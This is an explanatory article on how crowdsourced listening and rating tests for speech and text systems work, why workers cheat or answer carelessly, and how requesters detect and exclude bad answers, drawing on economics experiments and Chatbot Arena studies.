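# Cheating and low-quality responses in crowdsourced evaluation of speech and text systems

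## How crowdsourced evaluation works and what counts as cheating

Crowdsourced evaluation measures the quality of a computer system's output by paying many people over the internet to judge it. Developers use it for text-to-speech systems, which read written text aloud, for dialogue systems, which converse with a user, and for systems that write summaries, translations or answers to questions. The judges, called workers, take short paid tasks through an online platform such as Prolific or, until it closed in September 2026, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The requester is whoever posts the task and pays for it, such as a university lab or a company. Workers and requesters rarely meet. Workers listen at home with whatever headphones they have, and the requester sees little beyond the answers submitted, some of which come from workers who did not listen to the audio.

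### Why people still do the judging

Human judges cost more than software, which can score speech and text in seconds for almost nothing. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) argue that a paper about synthetic speech should still include a test with human listeners, unless its authors can justify leaving it out, because people are the end users of speech technology. They add that programs that predict listeners' scores learn from past ratings and may do badly on speech unlike their training data, such as speech in another language.

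Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested such programs in *Beyond Naturalness*. They planted errors in synthetic speech (stress on the wrong syllable, a pause in the middle of a phrase, a euphoric voice announcing a dog's death) and had three professional linguists mark 860 utterances for ten types of fault. Four score predictors and four audio language models (language models that accept sound as input) then judged the same clips. Neither group reliably detected the faults the linguists marked. *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* (2026) reports that one audio model, Qwen2-Audio, could not match human scores without further training and struggled even to tell fast speech from slow. The remedy was to train it on human scores, which helps only if the raters listened to the clips they scored.

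Language models already judge a lot of text, and capable ones often agree well with people, but it is hard to know when they will. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that a model running on local hardware can give an answer the same score on every run and still agree poorly with human raters. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites agreement between experts and a model that ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

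Kim proposes treating human ratings as the target and using the model's ratings as a cheap supplement. If the model's ratings account for 70% of the variation in the human ones, then 2,000 model ratings and 65 human ratings together are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. Reaching that precision takes at least 60 human ratings, however many model ratings are added. Each human rating now represents about 31 items, so fewer raters are needed, but a careless one does more harm.

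### From posting to payment

Much of the older research took place on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005. The platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Kauffman writes that it once had more than 500,000 workers signed up and that many of them, including Kauffman, relied on it as a full-time job.

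A requester on Amazon Mechanical Turk divided a job into pieces small enough to do in a web browser, called Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs). The requester set the reward and decided how many workers should do each HIT. Amazon suggested using several workers for subjective questions so that the requester could compare their answers. After a worker accepted, completed and submitted a HIT, the requester either approved the work and paid the worker or rejected it and withheld payment. If the requester did neither before a set deadline, the system approved the work automatically.

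Every approval or rejection also went on the worker's record. CloudResearch describes the approval rating as approved submissions divided by all submissions. Requesters could use a worker's history to decide who saw a task, and Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists the number of approved HITs among the ready-made requirements. A rejection could therefore cost a worker far more than the few cents at stake. If a worker has 95 approvals out of 100 and a requester demands 95%, one more rejection drops the worker to 94.1%, and it takes 19 approvals in a row to get back to 95%.

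Prolific works similarly. The worker finishes the study and enters a completion code, the requester reviews the submission, and approval triggers payment. According to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, approval becomes automatic after 21 days. Prolific removes workers who collect too many rejections, and the acceptance rate also helps determine which studies a worker sees. A less severe alternative to rejection is the return, in which the worker withdraws the submission and forgoes the pay, usually after a technical fault or a mistake about eligibility. Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* explains that the platform also caps the number of rejections in each study by default because they damage a worker's standing.

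An approved submission may still be useless. It may have been approved without anyone checking it, or the requester may have paid for it and then discarded it. Exclusion means leaving a worker's answers out of the analysis, while rejection means refusing to pay for them, and the two require different evidence. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows requesters to exclude workers who score below an accuracy threshold the requester set, but not to withhold their pay for that reason.

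### Four formats

The oldest and most common format for speech is the mean opinion score (MOS) test. The worker hears one clip at a time and rates it, usually from 1 for bad to 5 for excellent, and the requester averages the ratings for each system. For example, a worker hears a synthetic voice read "The library closes at six on Fridays" and clicks 4. Requesters also use this kind of scale to have workers rate the fluency or accuracy of written text. Cooper and colleagues warn against comparing MOS values from separate tests, because the other clips a listener hears in a session affect the ratings. They also note that it is now hard to tell good systems apart with basic MOS tests.

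In a preference test, workers compare outputs instead of rating each one separately. For example, a worker might read two summaries of the same news story and choose the one they prefer. Direct comparison can reveal finer differences than separate ratings, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems. Five systems make ten pairs, and ten systems make forty-five.

In a MUSHRA test ("multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"), a worker rates several versions of a sound on one page. The International Telecommunication Union's standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) sets out the current rules. The worker first hears a high-quality recording labelled as the reference, then rates each unlabelled version on a slider from 0 to 100. The unlabelled versions include a hidden copy of the reference and a deliberately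 poor version called the anchor. A worker might rate five versions 96, 74, 70, 63 and 15. The hidden reference also serves as a check on the listener, since the standard excludes anyone who rates it below 90 on more than 15% of the items.

That check assumes that nothing can sound better than the original, which was reasonable for the compressed audio the method was designed to test but is less so for modern synthetic voices. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) ran the test on three systems with trained native speakers of Hindi and Tamil, and the hidden recording averaged only 84 and 85 in the two languages. With averages that low, the standard rule would probably exclude many listeners who had followed the instructions. In Hindi, the anchor, which is meant to sound poor, averaged 71, above all three systems. The two best Hindi systems scored about 17 points below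 the human recording on the sliders, but were rated almost equal to it when listeners compared pairs without knowing which was which. Varadhan and colleagues suspect that listeners mark down anything that differs from the labelled recording. Cooper and colleagues go further, arguing that no true MUSHRA test exists for synthetic speech because there are no proper anchors.

In a rated live conversation, the worker uses the system and then fills in a questionnaire. In *Factors in Crowdsourcing for Evaluation of Complex Dialogue Systems* (Aicher, Hillmann and colleagues, 2024), 292 workers questioned a system about whether marriage is an outdated institution, using either a menu or speech. A typical worker spent half an hour hearing arguments and then rated statements about the system on a five-point scale. No two workers have quite the same conversation, so the requester cannot check for outliers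 as they could if twenty workers had rated the same clip.

### Bad answers and their causes

Buchholz and Latorre (2011), in *Crowdsourcing preference tests, and how to detect cheating*, ran 127 crowdsourced tests of text-to-speech systems and developed metrics to exclude cheaters. In the broad sense, a cheater is anyone who fails to meet the task's requirements or does not follow its instructions, whether intentionally or not. This definition suits a requester deciding which answers to keep, because a rating from someone who never played the audio is worthless whatever the reason. A narrower definition is better for judging blame, which matters when a rejection can deprive a worker of future work. In this narrower sense, cheating means knowingly breaking the task's conditions, while a careless response is one given with too little attention, with or without any wish to deceive.

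Suppose twenty workers rate the same clip in a MOS test. Nineteen give it a 4 or a 5, and the twentieth gives it a 1. The 1 could have several causes.

| Cause | What the twentieth worker did |
|---|---|
| False eligibility | Claimed to be a native speaker to get into the task, and could not follow the accent |
| Skipped work | Never played the clip, and clicked the first button on every page |
| Inattention | Played the clip while reading a message, and clicked without thinking |
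| Misunderstanding | Took 1 for the best mark, as in German schools |
| Poor equipment or hearing | Listened carefully through a crackling earphone |
| Honest disagreement | Heard everything clearly, and could not stand the flat intonation |

Of these, the false claim and the unplayed clip are cheating in the narrow sense. Even the false claim can be innocent, since someone who grew up with two languages may sincerely claim to be a native speaker of both. Workers who pass the task to a chatbot have also skipped it, although their answers can look careful. The misreading is at least partly the requester's responsibility. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* told requesters to reject work only where a worker had plainly made no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise people for unclear instructions or an honest mistake in reading them. Equipment problems are a constant risk of the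 method. ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* has people listen on their own devices in their own surroundings, and treats such tests as a complement to laboratory ones.

Real exclusions mix these causes. Aicher and colleagues dropped 90 of their 292 workers. Some had contradicted themselves on control questions. Others had spent under 30 seconds on an introduction that included a demonstration video of more than 90 seconds, or under two minutes on 55 closing questions. But the 90 also included people who reported technical problems or had not known what to do, so the 31% exclusion rate is not a cheating rate. Equipment can also spoil a rating without anyone noticing at the time. The system misheard about 15% of what its users said aloud, which the researchers attributed partly to workers ignoring the advice to wear a headset.

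Honest disagreement is part of what the test measures rather than a fault in the data, but it belongs in the table because it looks the same from outside. Cooper and colleagues stress that how natural a voice sounds depends on the listener and the context, and people may rate a system down because they dislike the speaker. Training does not remove these differences. The three linguists in the study by Bamgbose and colleagues had practised on 50 samples and refined their guidelines together, and they only had to mark each fault as present or absent. Their agreement, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for stress on the wrong syllable, but only 0.47 for intonation and 0.46 for expressiveness. If professionals disagree this much about whether a voice is expressive enough, a single rating of 1 from an untrained worker is weak evidence of anything. To narrow down the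 cause, a requester needs more answers from the same person or some record of what that person did.

### What bad answers do to a result

The damage a bad answer does depends more on which system it favours, if any, than on why it is bad. Random answers, which favour neither system, are the simpler case. Suppose attentive workers would report a difference *d* between two systems, and a share *c* of all answers is random. The random answers contribute nothing to the average difference, so the requester observes (1 − *c*)*d*.

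If attentive workers prefer system A to system B by 60% to 40%, but a fifth of all answers are random, A's share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. A still wins, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 16, which reduces the test's power to detect the win. The number of answers a test needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so this test needs about 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many.

| Share of random answers | Observed preference | Answers needed, relative to none random |
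|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60/40 | 1 |
| 10% | 59/41 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 58/42 | 1.56 |
| 30% | 57/43 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 55/45 | 4 |

A requester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 60/40 preference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 194 independent answers if everyone is attentive, and about 305 if a fifth are guessing. A perfect filter would save only about 60 of those answers, because the requester would still have to collect about 243 to be left with 194 good ones. If the bad answers are random and there are not too many of them, buying more answers is a reasonable remedy.

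Random clicks harm MOS tests more, because on a five-point scale they are also more scattered than real ratings. Suppose attentive raters would give system A an average of 4.2 and system B an average of 3.8, with a variance of 0.8 for each. If a fifth of the ratings are instead spread evenly from 1 to 5, the averages fall to 3.96 and 3.64. The gap shrinks by a fifth and the ratings are more scattered, so the test needs about 2.4 times as many ratings to tell the systems apart as reliably.

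If that fifth instead gives top marks to everything, A rises to 4.36 and B to 4.04. The gap is again 0.32, but both scores are now too high, and B passes a target of 4.0 that it should have missed. More ratings from the same mix of workers would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. The problem gets worse if the generous workers are unevenly spread, which can easily happen when different people rate different systems. If they supply 10% of A's ratings and 40% of B's, both systems average exactly 4.28, which hides the real difference between them.

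In preference tests, workers who always click the first option do no more harm than workers who answer at random, as long as each system comes first half the time. The order matters more if B always comes first. If A gets 60% of the genuine answers but a fifth of all answers are automatic clicks on B, A's share falls to 48% and B wins despite being the worse system.

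## Why anonymity and worker diversity are said to raise the risk

Much of the blame for bad answers in crowdsourcing falls on the workers' anonymity and the wide differences among them. Aicher and colleagues take this claim from Palogiannidi's 2013 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Crete, *Using crowdsourcing for grammar induction with application to spoken dialogue systems*. Palogiannidi called the great diversity of participants both the main advantage and the main disadvantage of crowdsourcing, and added that people tend to cheat "whenever it is possible, especially if anonymity is preserved".

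For her thesis, Palogiannidi paid workers to write sentences about air travel, from which software derived grammar rules for a spoken dialogue system. The thesis was not a study of honesty, but she reported that many workers cheated in some way to save time and money, and she thought the grammar would have been better if she had caught them sooner. The remark about anonymity, however, is on page 30, in a chapter on previous work, and Aicher and colleagues themselves call the tendency "supposed".

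Their own experiment suggests that "whenever it is possible" is too strong. Workers had to hear at least ten arguments about marriage and could then stop. Of the 202 workers whose data the researchers kept, only 13% stopped at ten, and most heard between 20 and 30. Even if all 90 excluded workers had stopped at ten, 60% of the original 292 would still have heard more than that. Workers using the menu version could click through the arguments without reading them, so the count may overstate their attention. But the speech version played every argument aloud, and 83% of the workers kept in that group also heard more than ten.

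### When cheating pays

The argument about anonymity is easier to test if it is put in terms of incentives. It assumes that a worker gains by skipping the work, probably won't get caught, and loses little if caught. A worker who cares only about money will then cheat whenever

((1 − p)w − pL) / t_cheat > w / t_honest

Here *w* is the pay for one task, *p* is the chance that the requester detects the cheating and withholds that pay, and *L* is whatever else the worker loses as a result, such as access to later tasks. The two times are how long the task takes with and without cheating. The left side is a cheat's average earnings per second, and the right side is an honest worker's.

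Suppose a rating task pays $0.20 and takes 60 seconds to do properly, but only 10 seconds to click through. An honest worker makes $12 an hour, and a cheat who never gets caught makes $72. If w is the payment per task, p is the probability of being caught, and t_cheat and t_honest are the times each approach takes, cheating stops paying better than honest work when getting caught costs the worker w(1 − p − t_cheat/t_honest)/p on top of the forfeited payment.

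| Chance of detection per task | Loss that removes the gain | The same loss in tasks' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $16.47 | 82 |
| 5% | $3.13 | 16 |
| 10% | $1.47 | 7 |
| 30% | $0.36 | 2 |
| 50% | $0.13 | less than 1 |

If the requester catches 30% of cheats, a loss of about two tasks' pay is enough to deter cheating. If the requester catches only 5%, the loss has to be about sixteen tasks' pay. Withholding the pay for the task itself, with no further penalty, deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 83%.

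Anonymity could matter in two ways, which people often confuse. A worker who is unobserved at home is harder to catch, which lowers *p*, and a worker whose name nobody knows may be harder to punish, which lowers *L*. But a requester can detect cheating without knowing a worker's name, for example by using gold questions, which are ordinary-looking items whose right answers the requester already knows. Knowing the name is also not much help if the requester cannot tell whether the worker played the clip.

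In this model, higher pay alone does not deter cheating, because workers who cheat receive it too. Doubling *w* doubles the loss needed to deter them. Higher pay helps only if workers who are caught also lose future tasks at the higher rate, or if people who feel fairly treated work more carefully, which the condition leaves out.

The condition also assumes that a worker who cheats can immediately start another task with the same pay. If tasks are scarce, the value of the 50 seconds saved depends on what else the worker can do with the time. At $6 an hour, it is worth about 8 cents, and the loss needed to deter cheating at a 5% chance of detection falls from $3.13 to $1.47. The condition's largest omission is conscience, since some people won't cheat even when they would earn more by doing so, and economists have measured roughly how many.

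### What honesty experiments found

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the result. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one student had lied, but honest reports would have been spread evenly over the six numbers, so they could estimate how much lying there was from the group's reports.

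Among 389 first-time participants, 35% claimed the full 5 francs and 6.4% reported a 6, which paid nothing. If everyone had been honest, each figure would have been about 16.7%. Presumably nobody lies in order to earn nothing, so those who reported a 6 had probably rolled one. Since honest people roll a 6 one time in six, the honest share was about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%. A similar calculation suggests that at most 22% would claim the maximum whatever they rolled. Many of the others lied by less than they could have, for example by claiming 4 francs. The payoff condition predicts that everyone will cheat as much as possible when there is no chance of detection and no penalty, but most of these students did not.

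The researchers also varied anonymity directly. In this version, participants took their winnings from an envelope of coins and sealed the rest inside. One group of 140 left the envelopes on their desks, so the experimenter could work out what each person had claimed. Another group of 137 dropped them into a box by the door, which made individual claims untraceable. In the desk group, 29% claimed the top amount, compared with 33% in the box group, and the two sets of claims did not differ significantly (p = 0.969). This suggests that anonymity makes little difference when nobody could have proved a lie anyway, but the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points, so it does not rule out a moderate effect.

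Experience made a clearer difference. Of 111 people who took part twice, 52% claimed 4 or 5 francs the first time and 77% the second time. Crowd workers may do the same kind of task hundreds of times, so results from first-time volunteers could overstate these workers' honesty.

To compare cheating in the laboratory and online, Dickinson and McEvoy (2020), in *Further from the Truth*, asked three groups to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads: students in a laboratory, students from the same pool working online under their own names, and Mechanical Turk workers. Within each group, about half the people earned a fixed sum and the others earned an extra $0.25 per head. The researchers also timed everyone and counted anyone who finished in under 45 seconds as a probable "fake flipper", because only about 1% of the fixed-pay students in the laboratory had been that fast.

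| | Students in the laboratory | Identifiable students online | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average heads reported, fixed pay | 5.13 | 4.67 | 5.16 |
| Average heads reported, paid per head | 5.66 | 5.28 | 6.15 |
| Probably never flipped, fixed pay | 1% | 16% | 50% |
| Probably never flipped, paid per head | 2% | 7% | 26% |

The Mechanical Turk workers lied most, reporting an average of 6.15 heads in 10 coin flips. Honest reports would average 5, and someone who lied as much as possible would report 10, so the workers took only about 23% of what they could have gained by lying. The students online, who knew that the researchers could identify them, reported fewer heads than the students in the laboratory, so working online did not in itself make people lie more for money.

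The timing data are more relevant to listening tests than the number of heads reported. About half of the Mechanical Turk workers on fixed pay seem to have skipped the coin flips altogether, even though they had nothing to gain from a false report. A listener who earns the same whether or not the clip plays is in much the same position. The students online were identifiable, yet 16% of them still seem to have skipped the flips, compared with 1% in the laboratory, so a lack of supervision seems to encourage shortcuts even without anonymity.

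How much anonymity adds to that is hard to say because, as Dickinson and McEvoy acknowledge, the groups also differed in other ways. The Mechanical Turk workers were about 14 years older on average than the online students and earned less for the task ($2 instead of $6 on fixed pay). The online students took part during the lockdowns of April 2020, while the other groups had taken part the previous autumn. Dickinson and McEvoy also note that some of the fast workers may have used a virtual coin. The lower rate of fake flipping among people paid for each head may not show greater effort, since their instructions were longer and took more time to read.

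### Accounts, records and false claims

Strictly speaking, workers on the paid platforms are pseudonymous rather than anonymous. A requester sees an account instead of a name, but the account persists from task to task and carries a history. *AVeCQ*, by Koutsos, Damle and colleagues, distinguishes anonymity, which protects workers' privacy and so encourages them to take part, from unlinkability, which goes further and prevents anyone from connecting the tasks that one worker has done. Platforms that keep an approval rating offer some anonymity but very little unlinkability.

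An account's history gives the worker something to lose. If a rejection shuts a worker out of just sixteen 20-cent tasks, and the worker has no other work in the meantime, it costs $3.20. That is enough to remove the gain from cheating when the chance of detection is 5%. Losing the account would have cost a full-time worker like Kauffman far more. Other people can abandon an account with little regret, so the same penalty deters some workers much more than others.

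However, a good record guarantees little about the next task. The Mechanical Turk workers whom Dickinson and McEvoy asked to flip coins all had completion ratings of at least 95%, but half of those on fixed pay probably skipped the flips. A rating can only reflect cheating that led to a rejection, so workers who cheat keep a clean record if the requester pays for their answers and then discards them.

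*Shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (2020) examined 38 studies and found that some people also used virtual private servers, which are rented remote computers, to fraudulently get around the platform's rules about who could take part. The practice was not new but had recently increased. These respondents gave particularly poor data, which could make the effect of an experimental treatment look weaker than it was. Kay (2025) went further and concluded that data from Mechanical Turk "simply cannot be trusted". This conclusion covers only one platform and does not separate the effect of anonymity from those of low pay or weak checks, but it casts doubt on the idea that a persistent account is enough to keep people honest.

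Anonymity may do as much harm by hiding good workers as by protecting bad ones. The 2011 blog post *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* describes Mechanical Turk as a "market for lemons", a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't see, so good sellers have less reason to stay. The post connects the lack of a public reputation system with the platform's low wages, which were often $1 an hour or less at the time. If that is right, the overall quality of the workforce can fall even if no individual worker becomes less honest.

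A worker who lies to get into a task gains the whole payment, not just the few seconds saved by skipping work, because an honest "no" to a screening question usually earns nothing. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) found that workers misstated things such as their demographics or which products they owned to meet a study's requirements. Sometimes the study announced these requirements, and sometimes workers inferred them from being turned away or from similar studies they had done. Most screening answers in their four Mechanical Turk studies were honest, but when researchers look for a rare group, impostors can make up a large share of the people who get in.

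Both can be true because of simple arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 workers answer a screening question and 5% of the ineligible ones lie.

| Truly eligible | Honest entrants | Impostors | Impostors' share of entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 71% |

When a requester wants native speakers of a small language, most of the panel could be people who don't speak it well, even if 95% of the ineligible workers tell the truth. With a widely spoken language, the requester may barely notice the liars. *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers*, by Wessling, Huber and Netzer, proposes a standing panel whose organisers keep collecting information about members and remove those who misrepresent themselves. Such a panel works because members' answers remain linked from one study to the next, so it can still keep their names from the requester.

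### Why a varied crowd is harder to check

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a typical crowd as people with unknown and very diverse abilities, skills, interests and objectives. The objectives bear most directly on cheating. One worker may be curious about the technology, while another may want to finish as many tasks as possible in limited time. They will value saving time and keeping a good record differently, so they can disagree about whether the same task is worth cheating on.

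Honest workers also differ in how well they know the language, what equipment they listen on and how generously they use the scale. These differences spread out their ratings, which makes cheats harder to detect.

Suppose 100 workers each rate 20 clips from 1 to 5. Ninety are honest, and their average ratings centre on 4.0. The other ten click at random, so their averages are around 3.0. If the requester flags everyone whose average is below 3.4, the requester will catch about nine of the ten random clickers. The number of honest workers wrongly flagged depends on how much their averages differ.

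| Spread of honest workers' averages (standard deviation) | Random clickers flagged | Honest workers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, a fairly uniform crowd | 9 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.60, a mixed crowd | 9 | 14 |

Although the mixed crowd contains no more cheats than the uniform one, most of the workers the requester flags in it are honest. Throwing out all the flagged workers' ratings would also remove the harshest honest judges and push the score up. Better methods than a simple cut-off exist, but all of them have to separate cheats from honest workers who answer unusually, which gets harder as the honest workers become more varied.

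Worker diversity makes cheating harder to detect, which lowers *p* in the payoff condition and could tempt more people to cheat if they realise it. Diversity does not obviously make workers less honest in itself.

### What variety is worth

Requesters accept this risk because they often need a varied crowd. Aicher and colleagues say one of the main attractions of crowdsourcing is flexible access to large, mixed groups of participants, including people with a particular background, such as native speakers or subject experts. A university laboratory can easily recruit students, who may agree closely about a synthetic voice, but their ratings are weak evidence of how it will sound to people over seventy who use it to read their post aloud.

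Using more workers also makes the average score more precise. Suppose workers' personal averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.6, and each worker's ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.8. With a budget of 200 ratings for a system, the standard error of the overall score is about 0.20 if ten people give 20 ratings each, and about 0.08 if a hundred people give two each. With only ten people, a couple of unusually harsh listeners can lower the score, and collecting more ratings from them does not help. The advantage of using more people is smaller when the same people rate both systems being compared, because a harsh listener lowers both scores.

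Spreading the work across many people makes cheats harder to find because each person gives fewer ratings. Twenty ratings from one person may be enough to tell a careful listener from a random clicker, but two are almost useless for this. A requester can reduce the problem by giving everyone a few extra items that serve only as checks, but must pay workers for the extra time.

### Voting without pay

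Voters on public chatbot voting sites are anonymous, like crowdworkers, but they are not paid. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example in the research, visitors type in a question and two unnamed language models answer it. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls it a tie or says both are bad, and only then sees which models wrote them. The site uses the votes to rank the models publicly. It had collected just over two million votes by October 2024, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024).

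Voters are unpaid, so they have no financial reason to rush or to take care. A visitor who only wants to know which models wrote the answers has to vote to find out, and any vote will reveal them.

Zhao and colleagues divide poor votes into three kinds. Apathetic votes come from people with no reason to try, who click more or less at random. Adversarial votes come from people trying to push a particular model up the ranking. Arbitrary votes come from people doing their best with a question that has no clear answer.

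To test the effect of apathetic voting, the researchers took a public set of 55,000 votes covering 64 models, treated it as the truth, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th to 34th when 10% of the votes were replaced, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st place. When only 5% were replaced, the first model fell two places instead of rising. Random votes don't favour any model, so these movements look like chance reshuffling among models that already had similar scores. The three models together also appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so each had relatively few votes to steady its position. A move of five places may therefore reflect only a small change in the underlying scores, which the ranking alone doesn't show.

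The experiment shows how sensitive the ranking was to careless votes. Zhao and colleagues say they could not estimate what share of the real votes were careless. When they replaced 10% of the votes with ones favouring a chosen model, each of the three models rose by at least four places. As in a paid test, votes that all lean the same way distort the results more than random votes do.

One study of arbitrary votes used four computer science students who were keen on the subject, had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. They compared models' answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. Measuring agreement on each of these five criteria for four pairs of models gave twenty scores, where zero is the agreement expected by chance. The highest was 0.27 and five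 were below zero. A requester who rejected voters for disagreeing with the others could therefore have rejected all four students.

Zhao and colleagues point out that people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which system is better overall. The site may therefore be able to spot an apathetic voter from a long series of votes, even when no single vote looks wrong, but only if it can link that person's votes together. In late 2024 it linked votes by internet address. It limited the number of votes from each address per day, compared each address's votes with past patterns, and used software to detect bots. The researchers thought these measures did more to stop bots than to separate careful people from careless ones.

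People's voting can also change for reasons unrelated to carelessness. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

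Inattention probably doesn't explain the rise in "both are bad" votes from 15.5% to 23.3%, though a site operator who saw only that figure might suspect it. Voters who had stopped reading the answers would also have become worse at picking the stronger model, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. Someone who chooses among four buttons at random will pick "both are bad" 25% of the time, so about 82% of all votes would have had to become random to produce the rise. The stronger models would then have lost most of their lead.

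Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as better models appeared. Returning voters became harsher, even when they judged the same pair of models again, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some apparent returning voters may be several people sharing a connection, but that would not explain why newcomers were harsher too. The result shows that carelessness did not grow much, but not that the votes were careful. If 10% of visitors had clicked at random throughout, the stronger model's share would have been just as flat, but too low the whole time.

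## Cheating found in text-to-speech listening tests

In a paid listening test, unlike on a public voting site, software can record whether each worker played the audio. Buchholz and Latorre put hidden play counters in their preference tests, and they appear to have been the first to measure how much excluding cheaters changes a listening test's results. Each of their 127 tests had about 70 pairs of speech samples, and an average of 7.3 workers judged each pair, giving about 510 answers per test and 65,000 altogether. They posted the tests in 75 groups, so they could also see what happened when workers returned to do more. To check the crowd's results, they repeated five of the tests in-house.

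### Cheats who come back

Some workers chose a winner without playing both samples. These answers became more common over time because the workers who gave them kept returning.

The share of bad answers can grow like this even if nobody becomes less honest. Suppose one worker in ten skips the audio and takes 10 seconds per task, while the others take 60. If everyone works for the same length of time, the cheaters supply 40% of the answers. If all the cheaters but only half the honest workers return for the next test, the cheaters' share rises to 57%. A requester who knows only that a tenth of the original workers cheated would greatly underestimate the share of bad answers.

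Completion times did not reliably expose these workers. Some seemed to spend a reasonable time on each task but were rotating among about ten open browser windows. A worker who spends 6 seconds on each of ten windows in turn appears to take a minute over every task. A minimum completion time would miss this worker and might catch an honest one who decides quickly.

Play counters can also miss cheating, since a worker can play both samples without listening. Buchholz and Latorre therefore also tried gold questions. In a trial with 103 gold questions, 12 of 20 workers always preferred the human voice and 4 chose at random. The 12 perfect records suggest that the questions were easy for anyone who listened. With only 20 workers, the true share of random clickers could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

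### Finding cheats by their answers

Most pairs in a preference test have no right answer, so the researchers also needed a way to detect cheaters from their ordinary judgements. They compared the answers of known cheaters with those of workers they trusted and derived two measures from the differences.

One check for cheating in paired listening tests is how often a worker prefers the second sample. If each system comes second half the time, a careful listener should choose the second sample in roughly half the pairs, whichever system they prefer. Over 50 pairs, a worker with no bias towards either position will nearly always choose it between 18 and 32 times. A worker who chooses it 45 times is probably clicking the same button without comparing the samples.

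The other measure is how far a worker's answers deviate from other workers'. It can catch people who click at random, whom the position measure misses because they choose the second sample about half the time, as attentive workers do. But when the two systems are close, it needs a lot of answers from each worker, or some pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. If listeners split 60/40 on every pair, an attentive worker will agree with the majority on about 30 pairs out of 50, and a random clicker on about 25. Either count can easily be off by five or more through luck.

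### What exclusion changed

Buchholz and Latorre then reanalysed the tests without the workers whom the two measures picked out.

| | All answers | After exclusion by both measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers kept | 100% | 81.5% |
| Mean preference difference | 11.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Tests with a significant difference | 57 of 127 | 60 of 127 |

The preference difference is the gap between the two systems' vote shares, so a 56/44 result is a 12-point difference. Removing workers at random did not help, so the improvement depended on which workers the researchers removed.

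The improvement is about as large as expected if most of the excluded answers were close to random. If they had contained no preference, removing them would have raised the mean difference from 11.6 to about 14.2 points. It rose to 13.6, which implies that the excluded answers still leaned towards the same system by about 3 points on average. Some of the excluded people were therefore probably listening at least part of the time.

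Exclusion gives the requester a modest gain. Detecting a difference of 13.6 points takes about 27% fewer answers than detecting one of 11.6, but exclusion also discards 18.5% of the answers. On balance, it helps a typical test about as much as buying 12% more answers, or roughly 60 in a test of this size, so it is not surprising that only three more tests reached significance.

Even this gain may be slightly overstated. The researchers set the exclusion thresholds on part of the same data, so the measures might do less well on new tests. Judging the deviation measure by the size of the preference difference is also a problem. Suppose 100 careful listeners split 60/40, and the requester removes ten of the 40 because they disagree with most of the others. The lead grows from 20 to 33 percentage points, although everyone listened. Removing workers at random would not reveal this, because it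 takes people from both sides.

Agreement with a more trustworthy test would be better evidence than a bigger lead. The in-house tests could provide that comparison, but five are too few to show a small improvement in agreement. The best reason to believe that the exclusions removed real cheating is that the measures were based on workers whom the play counters had already caught.

### When workers must type what they hear

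Cheating seems to be much rarer in tests that ask workers to write down what they heard. *Evaluating speech synthesis intelligibility using Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Wolters, Isaac and Renals, 2010) compared a crowdsourced test of this kind with a laboratory test. The sentences were grammatical but made little sense, so listeners could not guess words from context. Each worker earned $1 for transcribing 50 sentences.

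*The Intelligibility of Synthetic Speech in Noise and Reverberation* (Isaac, 2015) reports data that point to only one apparent cheat. Of the 229 workers who took part, 73% finished. Dropping six who were born outside the United States left 161, and two of these were excluded for an average word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the sentence) above 0.9. One of the two had trouble playing the clips. The other, the apparent cheat, reported no problem with the sound. The next worst worker had an error rate of 0.61 and got only five sentences completely wrong.

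A follow-up with simpler sentences had similar results. Of the 101 workers who accepted the task, 61 finished, and none of those had an average error rate above 0.32.

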